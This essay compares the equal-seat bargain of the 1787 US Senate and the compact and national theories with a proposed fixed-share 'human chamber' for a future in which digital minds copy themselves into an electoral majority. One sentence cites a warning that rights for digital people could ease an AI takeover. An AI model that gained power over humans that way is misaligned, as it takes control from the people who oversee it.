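# Equal representation of unequal units: federal senates as a model for a fixed human share of political power

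## Digital majorities and the idea of a human chamber

Several federations give every member state, province or canton the same number of seats in one house of the national legislature, however few people live there. Wyoming and California, for example, each elect two senators. Supporters of this rule, called equal-unit representation, say it protects small communities against large ones. Critics object that it makes some citizens' votes count for more than others'. A separate and much younger literature in philosophy and law concerns digital minds, possible minds that would run on computer hardware and have interests or claims of their own. Nobody has shown that any exist, but if they came to exist, lived under the same government as humans and had the vote, they could outnumber humans within years. Humans would then be in the position of a very small state.

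### How copying produces a majority

Human electorates grow slowly because each new voter takes nine months of pregnancy and then, in most countries, eighteen years. Someone with a digital mind and spare hardware could make another adult mind in the time it takes to copy the file. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) start from this difference in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*. They reason that as long as a digital mind earns more than its hardware costs, someone has a motive to buy more hardware and run more copies. The number of minds could then grow exponentially or faster until some other limit stopped it, and population changes that would take humans centuries could happen within a fraction of one lifetime. If a population of a million digital minds doubled every year, it would reach 16 billion after fourteen years, about twice the present human population. If it doubled every month, the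 same growth would take fourteen months.

Under one person, one vote, a majority of that size would control taxes, transfer payments and property law. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of a universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, which governments might adopt if AI put most people out of work. If digital minds have as good a claim to the payment as humans do, each new copy adds a claimant, and an equal payment shrinks until a human cannot live on it. A digital mind still can, because it is cheaper to run. Dividing the money according to how much each recipient benefits would be worse for humans, since the sum that buys one person a day of life might buy a digital mind a year. Humans would want an exception for themselves but would no longer have the votes to pass one.

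A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, disputes part of this. Many welfare states pay disabled people more because they need more, and few people think this unfair to everyone else, so a state could pay humans more than digital minds for the same reason. That seems right about payments, although a state that scaled payments to need would still have to pay each new copy. The argument does not justify giving humans more voting power, because citizens with greater needs do not get extra votes.

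The legal scholar Ryan Calo had described the voting problem some years earlier in *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw* (Calo, 2015). He imagines a machine that says it is self-aware, a claim nobody can discredit. The machine has read *Skinner v. Oklahoma*, a case in which the US Supreme Court described procreation as a basic civil right, and it claims the right to reproduce in the only way it can, by copying itself. The copies expect to count towards representation in Congress, and in time they ask for the vote. Granting both the right to reproduce and the right to vote to a being that can copy itself without limit would overwhelm the system of government, so one of them must be denied, and Calo leaves open which. In *Ideas wanted*, the Future of Humanity Institute similarly asked readers of the forum LessWrong how much of democracy could or should survive once people can copy "ems", human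 minds running as software.

Bostrom and Shulman (2023) later stated the choice as a general proposition in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*. Once it is possible to mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, they write, "we must either modify one-person-one-vote democracy or regulate such creation". They offer all their propositions tentatively. The wording of this one fits a particular abuse, in which a rich faction manufactures voters to support its cause. A population of independent digital minds that votes for its own interests and wins is a different case, because nobody has cheated. Limits on copying could prevent both if they came early enough. But once digital minds have the vote and are a majority, limits on further copying would leave that majority in place, and only changing the one-person-one-vote rule would alter the result.

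Digital minds are also hard to count. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, point out that equal voting presupposes persons whom officials can tell apart and count. A program that splits into a thousand duplicates and merges them again later the same day has no obvious number of votes. A rule that fixed the human share in advance would limit this problem without solving it, because a miscount would change how power is divided among digital minds but not the human share.

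### Three ways to divide resources

Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies for dividing resources between humans and "super-beneficiaries", beings that turn resources into well-being far more efficiently than any human can. This category is a little narrower than "digital minds". Policy A gives humans 100% of resources, Policy B gives super-beneficiaries 100%, and Policy C gives super-beneficiaries 99.99% and humans 0.01%.

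A total utilitarian, who ranks outcomes by the sum of well-being in them, should find C about 99.99% as good as B. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that from an ordinary human point of view C may also be at least 90% as good as A, because digital minds would make the economy so much larger. If total output were ten million times today's, a 0.01% share would be a thousand times what the world produces now. So before anyone knows which side will win, both sides have reason to give up some chance of their favourite outcome for a better chance of C. Someone who is unsure which moral theory is true has the same reason.

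The Effective Altruism Forum post objects that the 90% figure is given without an argument. The figure presumably rests on diminishing returns, the idea that extra wealth adds little once everyone is very rich. But Bostrom had suggested in earlier work that advanced technology might offer humans new and expensive ways of living extremely well, in which case the last 99.99% could matter a good deal to them. The case for compromise requires only that C be much better for each side than losing outright, not that the 90% figure be exact. The two researchers also do not treat 0.01% as the right share. One of several minimum levels in their 2023 propositions, with a plausible but weaker case behind it, is human control of something like 10% of all accessible resources and wealth.

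Shulman and Bostrom think it is easier to find a division that suits both sides than to keep to it once one side could overpower the other. Humans would depend on institutions that had to last indefinitely while a far larger and faster population lived under them. Digital minds, they think, might run at least thousands of times faster than human ones. At that speed, a guarantee lasting ten calendar years would have to survive tens of thousands of years of politics as digital minds experienced them. They add that if wars, revolutions and expropriations were as frequent in digital time as they have been in human history, a human would have to live through an implausible number of them to reach old age.

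The bargain also has to be fair to those who live under it later, most of whom had no part in making it. Shulman and Bostrom suggest asking whether people would accept the same arrangement among humans in similar circumstances, and they warn that privileging humans simply for being human may resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy. They think some restrictions could pass this test. They expect that if people could duplicate themselves at will, constitutions would change to stop the richest from buying elections with clones, perhaps by making the original share a vote with the copies. They would rely mainly on digital minds built to support the bargain to keep it in force.

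Policy C divides resources but does not mention votes. A share of resources is only as safe as the property law that defines it, and a majority can rewrite that law.

### The 2025 expert survey

How soon any of this might matter is very uncertain. The most detailed forecasts come from *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025), which surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025. The respondents were 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 20 academics in philosophy, cognitive science and other fields, 7 professional forecasters, and 4 people who claimed no specific expertise. Caviola and Saad defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, and asked respondents to consider only those whose capacity to fare well or badly was at least roughly as great as a human's.

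The median respondent gave a 73% chance that someone will eventually create such a mind. The median estimates were 20% by 2030, 40% by 2040, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100. For 2040, the median was about 50% among digital-minds researchers and AI specialists, 35% among academics and 15% among forecasters. Seven forecasters are too few to be strong evidence, but the gap is consistent with Caviola and Saad's warning that they probably recruited too many people who already thought digital minds likely or important.

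They then asked respondents to suppose that the first digital mind is a machine-learning system created by 2040, and to estimate how long all digital minds together would take to match the welfare capacity of a given number of humans. Welfare capacity here means the ability to gain or suffer in ways that matter morally.

| Humans matched in welfare capacity | Median, years after the first digital mind | Mean, leaving out answers of "never" |
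|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 12.9 |
| 1 million | 2 | 33.2 |
| 1 billion | 5 | 89.2 |
| 1 trillion | 10 | 497.6 |

There are about eight billion humans, so the median forecasts have digital minds' total welfare capacity passing humanity's between the fifth and the tenth year. The means are far higher because a few respondents expected growth to take centuries. These figures measure welfare capacity, not the number of voters. The welfare capacity of a thousand people might count as one citizen if it belongs to a single enormous system, or as a thousand if it is spread across a thousand modest ones. Caviola and Saad chose not to set a rule for telling one digital mind from the next, partly because they could not find a good one.

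Respondents also forecast public opinion ten years after the first digital mind. The median respondent expected half of citizens to favour basic protection from harm for digital minds and 30% to favour civil rights such as self-ownership. Only a tenth of respondents expected a majority to favour civil rights. The median respondent saw a 70% chance that, over the same ten years, at least 10,000 digital minds would be persistently demanding civil rights, which in this question included the vote. If these medians are roughly right, digital minds would pass humanity in welfare capacity while most humans still opposed giving them civil rights. If humans granted those rights later, they would be admitting a population that might already be larger than their own.

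### Refusing the vote, or fixing a share

Humans could prevent digital minds from forming an electoral majority by never letting them vote. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* reports that Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have already passed laws that bar AI from legal personhood and so, broadly, from holding rights.

However, excluding AI systems from political power may be a serious wrong. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) describe Emma, an imaginary AI system with roughly the cognitive makeup of an ordinary adult. Emma lives under laws and economic rules like everyone else but has no vote, no property and no say in those rules, which they discuss as a case of wrongful disenfranchisement. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar go further, arguing that a machine could have a claim to full political rights even if it felt nothing. They draw on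 John Rawls, for whom a citizen is anyone with a sense of justice and the capacity to form and pursue a conception of a good life. A machine with both would qualify, though they do not think any present system does. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes a case for giving digital people some rights, such as property and contract rights, but warns that certain rights could make a takeover easier by giving digital people more legitimate power.

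A human chamber would be meant to give digital minds political representation without giving them all political power. The idea borrows from ordinary constitutional design.

A bicameral legislature has two houses, and in the simplest form a bill becomes law only if both pass it. The lower house usually represents people by number, and the upper chamber often represents something else, such as regions. A federation is a union whose constitution divides power between a central government and constituent units (states, provinces or cantons), so that neither level can abolish the other by ordinary law. Some constituent units are also founding units, which existed before the union and agreed to form it. Many federations have an upper chamber that represents the units, and some give each unit equal seats, as the United States has done since the Connecticut Compromise of 1787. Entrenchment makes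 a rule legally harder to change than an ordinary law, for example by requiring a two-thirds vote or the consent of the units it affects.

The human chamber is a hypothetical legislative house that only humans would elect, with a fixed share of power whatever the number of digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom do not propose one. In its simplest form, it would sit beside a house that represented all persons by number, and every law would need the consent of both. Even if humans made up only one person in a thousand, they could block a confiscatory tax on human property, but they could not pass a law on their own. The chamber would therefore be better at preserving existing protections than at obtaining new ones. For example, inflation could erode the value of a fixed human pension while the other house declined to raise it. Entrenchment would also matter, and it would have to cover the procedure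 for amending the constitution. If a simple majority in a referendum of all persons could amend it, digital voters could abolish the human chamber without its members' consent.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar ask, but do not answer, whether humans and artificial persons would share one constitutional order or deal with each other as two distinct groups, somewhat as separate peoples do. A human chamber would combine the two by giving humans power as a group within a single legislature, as federal senates already do for small states. Does the reasoning for giving small states equal weight also justify a permanent fixed share for humans, and has equal weight in practice protected the people who relied on it?

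## How the small American states won equal Senate seats in 1787

The best-documented bargain over equal seats took place in Philadelphia, where delegates from twelve of the thirteen American states met between May and September 1787 and drafted the United States Constitution. Most of what historians know about it comes from the daily notes of James Madison of Virginia. Madison was a leading opponent of equal seats, so his record comes from one side of the dispute.

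### Equal votes before the Convention

The small states already had an equal vote when the Constitutional Convention met in 1787. In September 1774 the Continental Congress, in which the colonies coordinated their resistance to Britain, had given each colony one vote because it had no way to find out how important each one was. The Articles of Confederation, which had united the states since 1781, kept that rule and could be changed only if every state agreed.

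On 3 February 1787, Delaware's legislature passed an act letting the state's five delegates agree to any useful change in the Articles of Confederation except one to the clause giving each state one vote. The Quill Project's *Grand Convention at Philadelphia, May to September, 1787* (2021) reproduces the act.

Some Pennsylvanians saw that the same rule might govern the Convention. While the delegates waited for enough states to arrive, Gouverneur Morris urged the large states to refuse the small ones an equal vote in the proceedings. The Virginians blocked the idea. According to a footnote by Madison in Alderfer's *CC Day 3*, an edition of the notes for 28 May, they feared a fatal quarrel and thought it would be easier to talk the small states out of equality during the debates than to take it from them at the start. Delaware therefore had the same vote as Virginia on every question, including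 whether the states should keep their equal votes.

### The Virginia Plan and the New Jersey Plan

On 29 May Edmund Randolph, the governor of Virginia, presented the Virginia Plan, which would replace the single-house Congress with a national legislature of two houses. Each state's votes would be in proportion to the money it contributed or its number of free inhabitants. As Madison reports in *Wednesday, May 30*, George Read of Delaware reminded the delegates of his state's instructions and warned that Delaware's delegates might have to leave if states lost their equal votes. Madison answered that equal votes had suited the existing union because it depended on state governments to cooperate with its decisions, which gave large states extra weight whatever the voting rule. Under the new plan, he said, laws would take effect without that cooperation, so a small state's vote would count for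 as much as a large one's. The delegates put off the decision.

When the delegates returned to the question in June, Roger Sherman of Connecticut proposed a plan close to the final arrangement, with votes based on free population in the first house and one vote for each state in the second. Madison records in *Monday, June 11* that equal votes in the second house lost by six states to five. *Notes on Debates by John Lansing*, a separate record by a New York delegate, lists the same five states in favour.

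William Paterson of New Jersey responded with the New Jersey Plan, whose text is in Madison's *Friday, June 15*. It kept the single-house Congress and its equal votes but added powers to tax imports, regulate trade and use force against disobedient states. According to Madison, Connecticut and New York supported the plan because they wished to give Congress only a few new powers, while New Jersey and Delaware objected to a national government because its advocates insisted on proportional representation. John Dickinson of Delaware told Madison that some small-state delegates wanted a good national government with two houses, but would sooner submit to a foreign power than lose equality in both. Charles Pinckney of South Carolina likewise said, in the debate reported in Madison's *Saturday, June 16*, that New Jersey would drop its scruples and join the national system if it were given an equal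 vote.

The delegates rejected the New Jersey Plan on 19 June (Teaching American History, *CC Day 22*). Ten days later they voted six states to four, with Maryland divided, against giving the states equal votes in the first house. From then on the small states concentrated on winning equal votes in the second.

### The case for equal seats

In a speech recorded in Madison's *Friday, June 29*, William Samuel Johnson of Connecticut observed that one side of the debate treated the states as districts of a single society and the other treated them as separate societies. He said the states were both, so one house should represent the people and the other the states. He also argued that the states needed some means of defending themselves if they were to go on existing. Oliver Ellsworth, also of Connecticut, then moved to give each state an equal vote in the second house, calling the union "partly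 national, partly federal".

Ellsworth denied that equal votes in the Senate would let a minority rule. The larger population would still control the first house, and the small states would only have a check on it, as the House of Lords had on the Commons. He could foresee no particular abuse, but he gave an example, which Madison records in *Saturday, June 30*. If a trade treaty allowed only three or four free ports, the large states might combine to put them in Boston, Philadelphia and somewhere on the Chesapeake. Gunning Bedford of Delaware argued that ambitious states would use extra votes if they had them. Every delegation was already voting its state's interest, he said, and Georgia sided with the large states because it expected to become one.

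Sherman gives another reason for equality in Madison's *Saturday, July 14*. He wanted it less for the small states than for the state governments, which he said could not survive without a veto in the national legislature. James Wilson of Pennsylvania replied that large states were no less attached to their own existence than small ones. Wilson seems to have had the stronger argument, because the plan under discussion already let state legislatures choose the second house, so state governments would have had a voice in it even with proportional seats.

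Paterson argued that if no confederation existed, the states were equal sovereigns and none could be bound without its consent. If one did exist, he said, it gave each state an equal vote and required unanimity for any change. Wilson said that the large states had conceded equality only under the pressure of war, and Paterson answered that a giver cannot take back a gift unless the recipient agrees. Paterson also compared states to citizens (Teaching American History, *Saturday, June 9*). He said that a rich man does not get more votes than a poor one for paying more tax, so a large state should not get more votes than a small one. The comparison assumes that the members of the union are states and not people, which was the point in dispute.

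Paterson's colleague David Brearley conceded more. He asked whether it was fair for Georgia to have an equal vote with Virginia, and answered that he "would not say it was". The only remedy he saw was to erase the existing boundaries and divide the country into thirteen equal parts.

### The case against

Wilson held that all authority comes from the people, so equal numbers of people should have equal numbers of representatives. On 30 June he asked whether the delegates were forming a government "for men, or for the imaginary beings called States". He said that, by the estimates then in use, seven states with 24 ninetieths of the population could outvote the other six. He granted that the first house would stop this minority from passing laws against the majority's wishes, but said the minority could still block laws. He added that the existing Congress had failed by doing too little.

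Ellsworth later asked Wilson whether he had ever seen a good measure fail in Congress for lack of a majority of states, and said he himself had not. Madison's notes record no reply from Wilson. Wilson had earlier blamed the smaller states for defeating the impost, an import tax meant to give Congress its own revenue. But the impost failed because it needed the consent of every state, not just a majority.

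Madison thought that a minority with a veto could block necessary measures until it got others that it wanted, and could act alone through any powers that belonged only to the second house. He expected the problem to grow as new states joined, each with an equal vote. He also tested the "partly federal" argument by proposing that votes be equal where the government acted on states and proportional where it acted on people, and he challenged the other side to name a single case of the first kind. Sherman said that he expected the legislature sometimes to ask the states for quotas of money, which was a real example but a small part of what the new government would do.

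Alexander Hamilton of New York called the dispute "a contest for power, not for liberty". He put Delaware's population at forty thousand and Pennsylvania's at four hundred thousand. With a tenth of Pennsylvania's votes, Delaware would lose power as a state, but each of its citizens would have the same vote as a Pennsylvanian and would be just as free. This rebuts the charge that proportional votes degrade the citizens of a small state, but it doesn't resolve Ellsworth's worry about the ports, since people with equal individual votes can still lose repeatedly to a larger group with other interests.

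### Threats to leave

Both sides also made threats. Paterson said on 9 June that New Jersey would never join on the Virginia Plan's terms and that he would rather live under a despot. Wilson answered that Pennsylvania would not join on any other terms. On 30 June Bedford warned that if the large states dissolved the Confederation, the small ones would find "some foreign ally, of more honor and good faith". Madison's *Thursday, July 5* records Gouverneur Morris's reply that the country must unite, and "if persuasion does not unite it, the sword will". Bedford then explained that he had meant only that foreign creditors might side with the small states if the large ones broke the agreement.

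It is hard to know how seriously to take the small states' threat to stay out of the union. Nathaniel Gorham of Massachusetts pointed out that Delaware would be at Pennsylvania's mercy outside the union, and that New Jersey, which had little foreign trade, would keep paying the taxes that Pennsylvania and New York levied on the goods it consumed. Madison did not believe either would stay out of a fair government for long. He wanted the large states to propose a just plan and wait for the others to join. The large states did not try this, so the threat was never tested.

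### From a tie to a majority of one state

Ellsworth's motion came to a vote on 2 July. Madison, in *Monday, July 2*, gives the result as five states to five, with Georgia divided. Concordia University Irvine's *Monday, July 2, 1787* attributes the tie to two unexpected events. Luther Martin alone cast Maryland's vote, in favor, because a colleague who would have voted no and divided the state arrived late. Abraham Baldwin of Georgia then voted yes, although he had said three days earlier that he would vote no. His vote divided Georgia, which would otherwise have voted against the motion and defeated it.

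The delegates agreed to send the problem to a committee of one member from each state. Wilson objected that such a committee would decide by the rule in dispute, an equal vote for each state. Its membership also favoured a compromise. The small states sent firm supporters of equality, including Paterson, Bedford and Martin. Pennsylvania's seat went to Benjamin Franklin rather than Wilson, and Teaching American History's *Gerry Committee* notes that Virginia's went to George Mason rather than Madison. Sherman, sitting in for Ellsworth, suggested that no vote of the second house should count unless the states in the majority also contained a majority of the people, but the committee gave the idea little attention. Its report of 5 July gave each state an equal vote in the second house, on condition that the first house have proportional seats and control of money bills.

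Two days later the equal-vote clause survived by six states to three, with two divided, although Madison's *Saturday, July 7* explains that some delegates held back their opposition because a final vote was still to come. On 14 July Pinckney offered a last alternative, a second house of 36 members, with one for Delaware and up to five for Virginia. This was an early form of degressive proportionality, under which larger units get more seats but fewer per person. Madison supported the plan as a reasonable compromise. Jonathan Dayton of New Jersey said the small states could never give up their equality, and the motion lost by six states to four.

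Some delegates also wanted to protect the existing states against future ones in the West. Morris had proposed permanently fixing the number of representatives from the Atlantic states, and Elbridge Gerry of Massachusetts now moved that new states together should never have more members in the first house than the founding states. Sherman objected that the delegates' grandchildren were as likely to live in the new states as in the old. The motion lost five states to four, with Pennsylvania divided. The founding states would thus have equal votes with one another and with every later state, but no guaranteed share as a group.

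The final vote came on 16 July. According to Madison's *Monday, July 16*, Connecticut, New Jersey, Delaware, Maryland and North Carolina voted for the whole compromise, and Pennsylvania, Virginia, South Carolina and Georgia voted against it. Massachusetts was divided, with Gerry and Caleb Strong in favour and Rufus King and Gorham opposed. New York's delegates had gone home, New Hampshire's had not yet arrived and Rhode Island had sent none.

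| State | Seats proposed in the first house | 11 June | 2 July | 7 July | 16 July |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut | 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| New Jersey | 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Delaware | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Maryland | 6 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| New York | 6 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Absent |
| North Carolina | 5 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Massachusetts | 8 | No | No | Divided | Divided |
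| Georgia | 3 | No | Divided | Divided | No |
| South Carolina | 5 | No | No | No | No |
| Pennsylvania | 8 | No | No | No | No |
| Virginia | 10 | No | No | No | No |

The five states that carried the compromise were due 21 of the 65 seats in the first House of Representatives, and the four that opposed it were due 26. If either Gerry or Strong had voted no, Massachusetts would have voted no, and the motion would have failed on a tie.

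Randolph asked for an adjournment so that the large states could decide what to do. Paterson offered to second a motion to adjourn for good. John Rutledge of South Carolina saw no point in waiting, because the small states would not change their demand and the large states had only to decide whether to yield. Several large-state delegates met the next morning. Some wanted to write their own constitution and recommend it separately, others leaned toward giving in, and they parted without a plan. Madison thought the meeting probably convinced the small states that they had nothing more to fear.

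### Money bills and the three-fifths ratio

In return, the large states were promised that bills to raise or spend money would begin in the first house and that the second could not amend them. Gerry called this the "corner stone" of the deal. Madison thought it worthless because senators who wanted a money bill could find a member of the first house to introduce it, suggest amendments to members privately, and reject the bill until it came back in the form they wanted. The finished Constitution kept the Senate's equal votes but weakened the concession. It requires only revenue bills to begin in the House of Representatives, and it lets the Senate amend them.

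The resolution of 16 July also contained a rule for counting enslaved people. It tied seats in the first house to each state's share of direct taxes, and set those shares by a ratio Congress had recommended in 1783, which counted all free inhabitants and three-fifths of enslaved people. Enslaved people could not vote, so the ratio gave extra seats to the states that held them in slavery. Gerry had asked in June why people the South treated as property should count towards representation when northern cattle and horses did not.

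The delegates had approved the three-fifths ratio on 11 June, by nine states to two in Madison's count, with New Jersey and Delaware opposed. (Lansing's count was ten to one.) So the small states did not get their equal votes in exchange for agreeing to the ratio. But by 16 July it was part of a single package, and a state that wanted equal votes in the second house had to vote for the three-fifths ratio in the first.

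Madison argued that slavery, not size, was the real division among the states. On 30 June he said that any interest in danger of attack should have a constitutional means of defence, but that the interests that needed one were the North and the South. He had considered giving the North the advantage in one house by counting only free people, and the South the advantage in the other by counting enslaved people in full. He did not propose it, partly because he did not want to encourage the quarrel. Teaching American History's *The Three-Fifths Clause Revisited* observes that in the last days before the compromise, the difference between large and small states did become less important than the difference between states with many enslaved people and states with few. Madison could therefore accept that a threatened minority should be protected and still think the Convention was protecting the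 wrong one.

### The guarantee in Article V

A majority that could amend the Constitution might later take away the small states' equal votes. The delegates settled most of the amendment procedure a week before they finished. According to Teaching American History's *Monday, September 10*, Sherman proposed that amendments require the consent of the states, apparently all of them. Wilson first tried to reduce this to two-thirds, which failed by one state, and then to three-quarters, which nobody opposed. Rutledge refused to accept any procedure that let other states change the articles on slavery, so the delegates shielded two of those articles, including the one protecting the slave trade, from amendment until 1808.

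Five days later, Sherman used that proviso as a precedent, arguing that if the slave-importing states had special protection, the others should too. In *Saturday, September 15*, Madison reports Sherman's fear that three-quarters of the states might abolish particular states altogether or deprive them of their equality in the Senate. Sherman moved that no state, without its consent, should "be affected in its internal police", meaning the government of its own affairs, or lose its equal vote in the Senate. Madison warned that every state would then want a special clause of its own. The motion lost by eight states to three, with only Connecticut, New Jersey and Delaware in favor. Sherman then moved to strike out Article V, the whole amendment procedure, and lost by eight states to two, with Delaware divided.

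Gouverneur Morris, who had opposed equal votes all summer, then proposed the second half of Sherman's proviso by itself. Under it, no state could lose its "equal suffrage in the Senate" without its consent. Madison attributes the motion to "the circulating murmurs of the small States". The delegates accepted it without debate or opposition, two days before they signed the Constitution.

The clause gives each state a separate veto. Three-quarters of the states can change almost anything else in the Constitution, but they cannot reduce one state's vote in the Senate below the others' unless that state agrees. The protection has no end date, unlike the one for the slave trade, and it covers states that joined later. But it protects only equality, so an amendment could give every state three senators. It does not protect the Senate's powers, and because the delegates refused the first half of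 Sherman's proviso, it does not protect a state's control of its own affairs. The text also leaves open whether an amendment could first repeal the clause itself.

### Leverage or principle

The delegates who changed sides seem to have accepted equal Senate votes to secure an agreement, not because a shared principle had convinced them that equal votes were fair. Five states supported equality whenever they were present and three always opposed it, so the evidence comes mainly from Massachusetts and North Carolina. Two Massachusetts delegates, Gerry and Strong, explained their positions, and neither argued that equal votes were right. Gerry said on 7 July that he would rather accept equality than have no agreement. He had earlier called the equal votes in the Confederation an injustice that he had supported against his own judgment. Strong said on 14 July that without a compromise the Union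 would soon dissolve.

North Carolina's reasons are less clear. Hugh Williamson thought the committee's proposals the most objectionable he had yet heard, but he had also said that both sides must concede something. William Davie, who sat on the committee, objected that proportional seats would give the second house about ninety members at the start if even the smallest state had one, too many for its work. He also saw no reason why the government should not act partly on states and partly on people. Concern about the size of a proportional second house and some sympathy for Johnson's principle may have helped persuade the state's delegates.

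The delegates as a whole gave little weight to the argument that the existing agreement bound them. Paterson had said that the states could undo only unanimously what they had done unanimously, yet the Convention provided that the new Constitution would take effect once nine states had ratified it. The delegates dropped the Confederation's unanimity rule but kept equal votes in one house because a determined group insisted on them.

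That group's power came from its members' equal votes inside the Convention and from the large states' unwillingness to act alone. Outside the Convention, its members were the weaker side. Size did not fully determine who belonged to the group. Maryland, due six seats in the first house, voted for equality on 16 July, while Georgia, due only three, voted against it. Bedford said that Georgia expected to grow, so on his account the motive was again interest rather than principle.

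Principle mattered more to the form of the bargain. Sherman had proposed equal votes for the states in one house, and Johnson and Ellsworth gave a reason for limiting equal votes to that house. Their reasoning gave reluctant delegates something they could defend at home.

Madison himself had to defend equal Senate seats in a newspaper essay of 27 February 1788, reproduced in the Center for the Study of the American Constitution's *Federalist 62* (2024). He wrote that the small states would probably never accept a government that suited the large states better, so the large states had to choose between the proposed government and something worse, and it was prudent to "embrace the lesser evil". He added that equal votes recognised the sovereignty the states still had and helped to preserve it, which ought to please large states as much as small ones. He had rejected this second argument throughout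 the previous summer and was now campaigning for ratification, so the first is probably closer to what he believed.

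## A compact of states or one people: two justifications for equal weight

In the bargain of 1787, delegates gave the small states equal Senate seats without deciding whether those states had a right to them. Americans later argued over that right using two theories of where the Constitution gets its authority. Compact theory holds that a union gets its authority from an agreement among its units, while national theory holds that the authority comes from one people, of which the units are only parts. Under compact theory, a state may have a claim to equal weight whatever its population, but under national theory equal seats need some other defence.

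### The compact argument

Paterson and Johnson had used parts of the compact argument at the Convention. In full, it runs:

1. A union's authority comes from an agreement among its constituent units.
2. Before the agreement each unit was independent, so the others could not bind it without its consent, however many people they had.
3. Independent units are therefore equals as parties to the agreement.
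4. A unit keeps that equal standing wherever it has not agreed to give it up.
5. So each unit is entitled to equal weight in the union's decisions, except where it has agreed to less, and it cannot lose that weight without its consent.

The best-known early statements of the first premise date from 1798, when two state legislatures protested against the Alien and Sedition Acts, federal laws that let the president deport foreigners and punished some criticism of the government. The Kentucky General Assembly's *Kentucky Resolutions*, which Thomas Jefferson drafted in secret, declare that each state joined the compact "as a state, and is an integral party". They argue that because the parties have no common judge, each may decide for itself when the federal government has exceeded its powers. Virginia's version, written by Madison and reproduced in the Bill of Rights Institute's *Virginia and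 Kentucky Resolutions*, also derives federal power from a compact among the states and says they may "interpose" against a dangerous abuse. In 1799 Kentucky called nullification, by which states treat a federal law as void, "the rightful remedy". As Teaching American History points out, Virginia had claimed less for a single state. *Contemporary Opinion of the Virginia and Kentucky Resolutions* reports that Maryland's House of Delegates rejected Kentucky's first resolutions by 58 votes to 14.

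Neither legislature was writing about Senate seats. St. George Tucker, a Virginia judge, made the connection in 1803 in his edition of *Blackstone's Commentaries*, a standard English law book. If the Constitution had abolished the distinction between states, he wrote, there would perhaps have been no good reason to give Delaware as many senators as Virginia. But he argued that senators represented the states as sovereigns, and that the smallest republic is as sovereign as the most powerful monarchy. He thought the House's exclusive right to originate revenue bills would stop small states from using their extra weight to burden large ones. That was optimistic, since the Senate could amend those bills.

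The weak step in the compact argument is from equal standing to equal votes. Being an equal party gives a state the right to refuse an agreement, but it does not settle how votes are divided afterwards. Two companies with the same legal standing can form a joint venture and split it 80 to 20. Strict independence would require unanimity, because a state outvoted by a majority of equal states is bound against its will, just as it would be if outvoted by a majority of people. The compact argument is stronger when it rests on the promise itself. The states could have agreed to something else, but they agreed to equal Senate votes, and under Article V no state can lose its equal vote without its consent.

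Justice Clarence Thomas restated the first premise in his dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court's *U.S. Term Limits, Inc. v. Thornton* (1995). Arkansas voters had barred from the ballot anyone who had served three terms in the House or two in the Senate, and five justices struck the rule down. Thomas, joined by the other three, argued that the Constitution's authority rests on "the consent of the people of each individual State", not the consent of the nation's people as a whole. The Constitution took effect only among the states that ratified it, so North Carolina stayed outside until its own convention accepted. The states also ratify amendments and elect members of Congress separately, and Thomas found no procedure for the American people to act as a single body. He treated the peoples of the states, rather than their governments, as the parties to the compact. He did not revive nullification,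 and he accepted that each state's people had agreed to obey amendments they voted against.

### Calhoun's concurrent majority

John C. Calhoun of South Carolina, vice president from 1825 to 1832 and later a senator, took compact theory furthest. In his *Fort Hill Address* (1831), he treated a state's right to block federal acts it judged unconstitutional as the fundamental principle of the American system. His state nullified a federal tariff the next year, then backed down when Congress passed a compromise. Madison denied that Virginia had ever endorsed nullification.

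Calhoun's general theory starts from conflicting interests rather than states. In *Union and Liberty*, a collection of his political writings, he argues that elections make rulers answer to voters but only move power from the rulers to the majority. Taxes and public spending never fall equally, so some people pay more than they get back and others get back more than they pay. Whichever side has the majority will use its power to benefit itself. Written limits will not hold, because the majority controls the government that interprets them. Calhoun concludes that the only reliable protection is to give each major interest a veto. He calls a simple count of voters the "numerical majority" and the separate agreement of each interest the "concurrent majority". If nothing can pass unless every interest agrees, he expects the fear of anarchy to make them compromise.

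He regarded Congress as a partial example, in which one house represented population and the other represented states. To show the effect, he calculated the smallest group of states that could pass a law when there were thirty states, assuming that each state's members voted together. He used the "federal" population count, which included only three-fifths of enslaved people.

| Who must approve a bill | Smallest group of states that could pass it | Its share of the population |
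|---|---|---|
| House only | 6 | 51% |
| Senate only | 16 | 21% |
| Both houses | 16 | 59% |
| Both houses, over a president's veto | 20 | 75% |

Adding the Senate to the House raised the minimum support for a law from 51% to 59% of the population. Calhoun concluded that equal seats made the government more popular in character, because it needed more people's agreement to act. His figures also support the opposite complaint, that the sixteen smallest states, with 21% of the population, could defeat any bill the other 79% wanted.

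Calhoun's theory does not fit equal state votes very well. It calls for vetoes for groups with distinct interests, and sixteen small states need not share an interest. It also assumes that the majority within each group can be trusted to speak for all its members. In South Carolina, more than half the population was enslaved and had neither a vote nor a veto. The Bill of Rights Institute's *Is the Concurrent Majority Theory Faithful to the Ideals of the Constitution?* explains that Calhoun wanted the South to use concurrent majorities to protect slavery from the more populous North. His analysis of majorities could still be right, but a veto also protects whatever power a minority already has over other people.

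### The argument from one people

James Wilson's objection to representing "imaginary beings" contains most of the national argument:

1. A union's authority comes from a single people.
2. The members of that people are individuals, and they are political equals.
3. A unit has no claim to political weight beyond the claims of the individuals who live in it.
4. Equal seats for unequal units give some individuals more voting weight than others.
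5. So nobody owes the units equal seats, and the arrangement is justified only if it serves the whole people well enough to outweigh that inequality.

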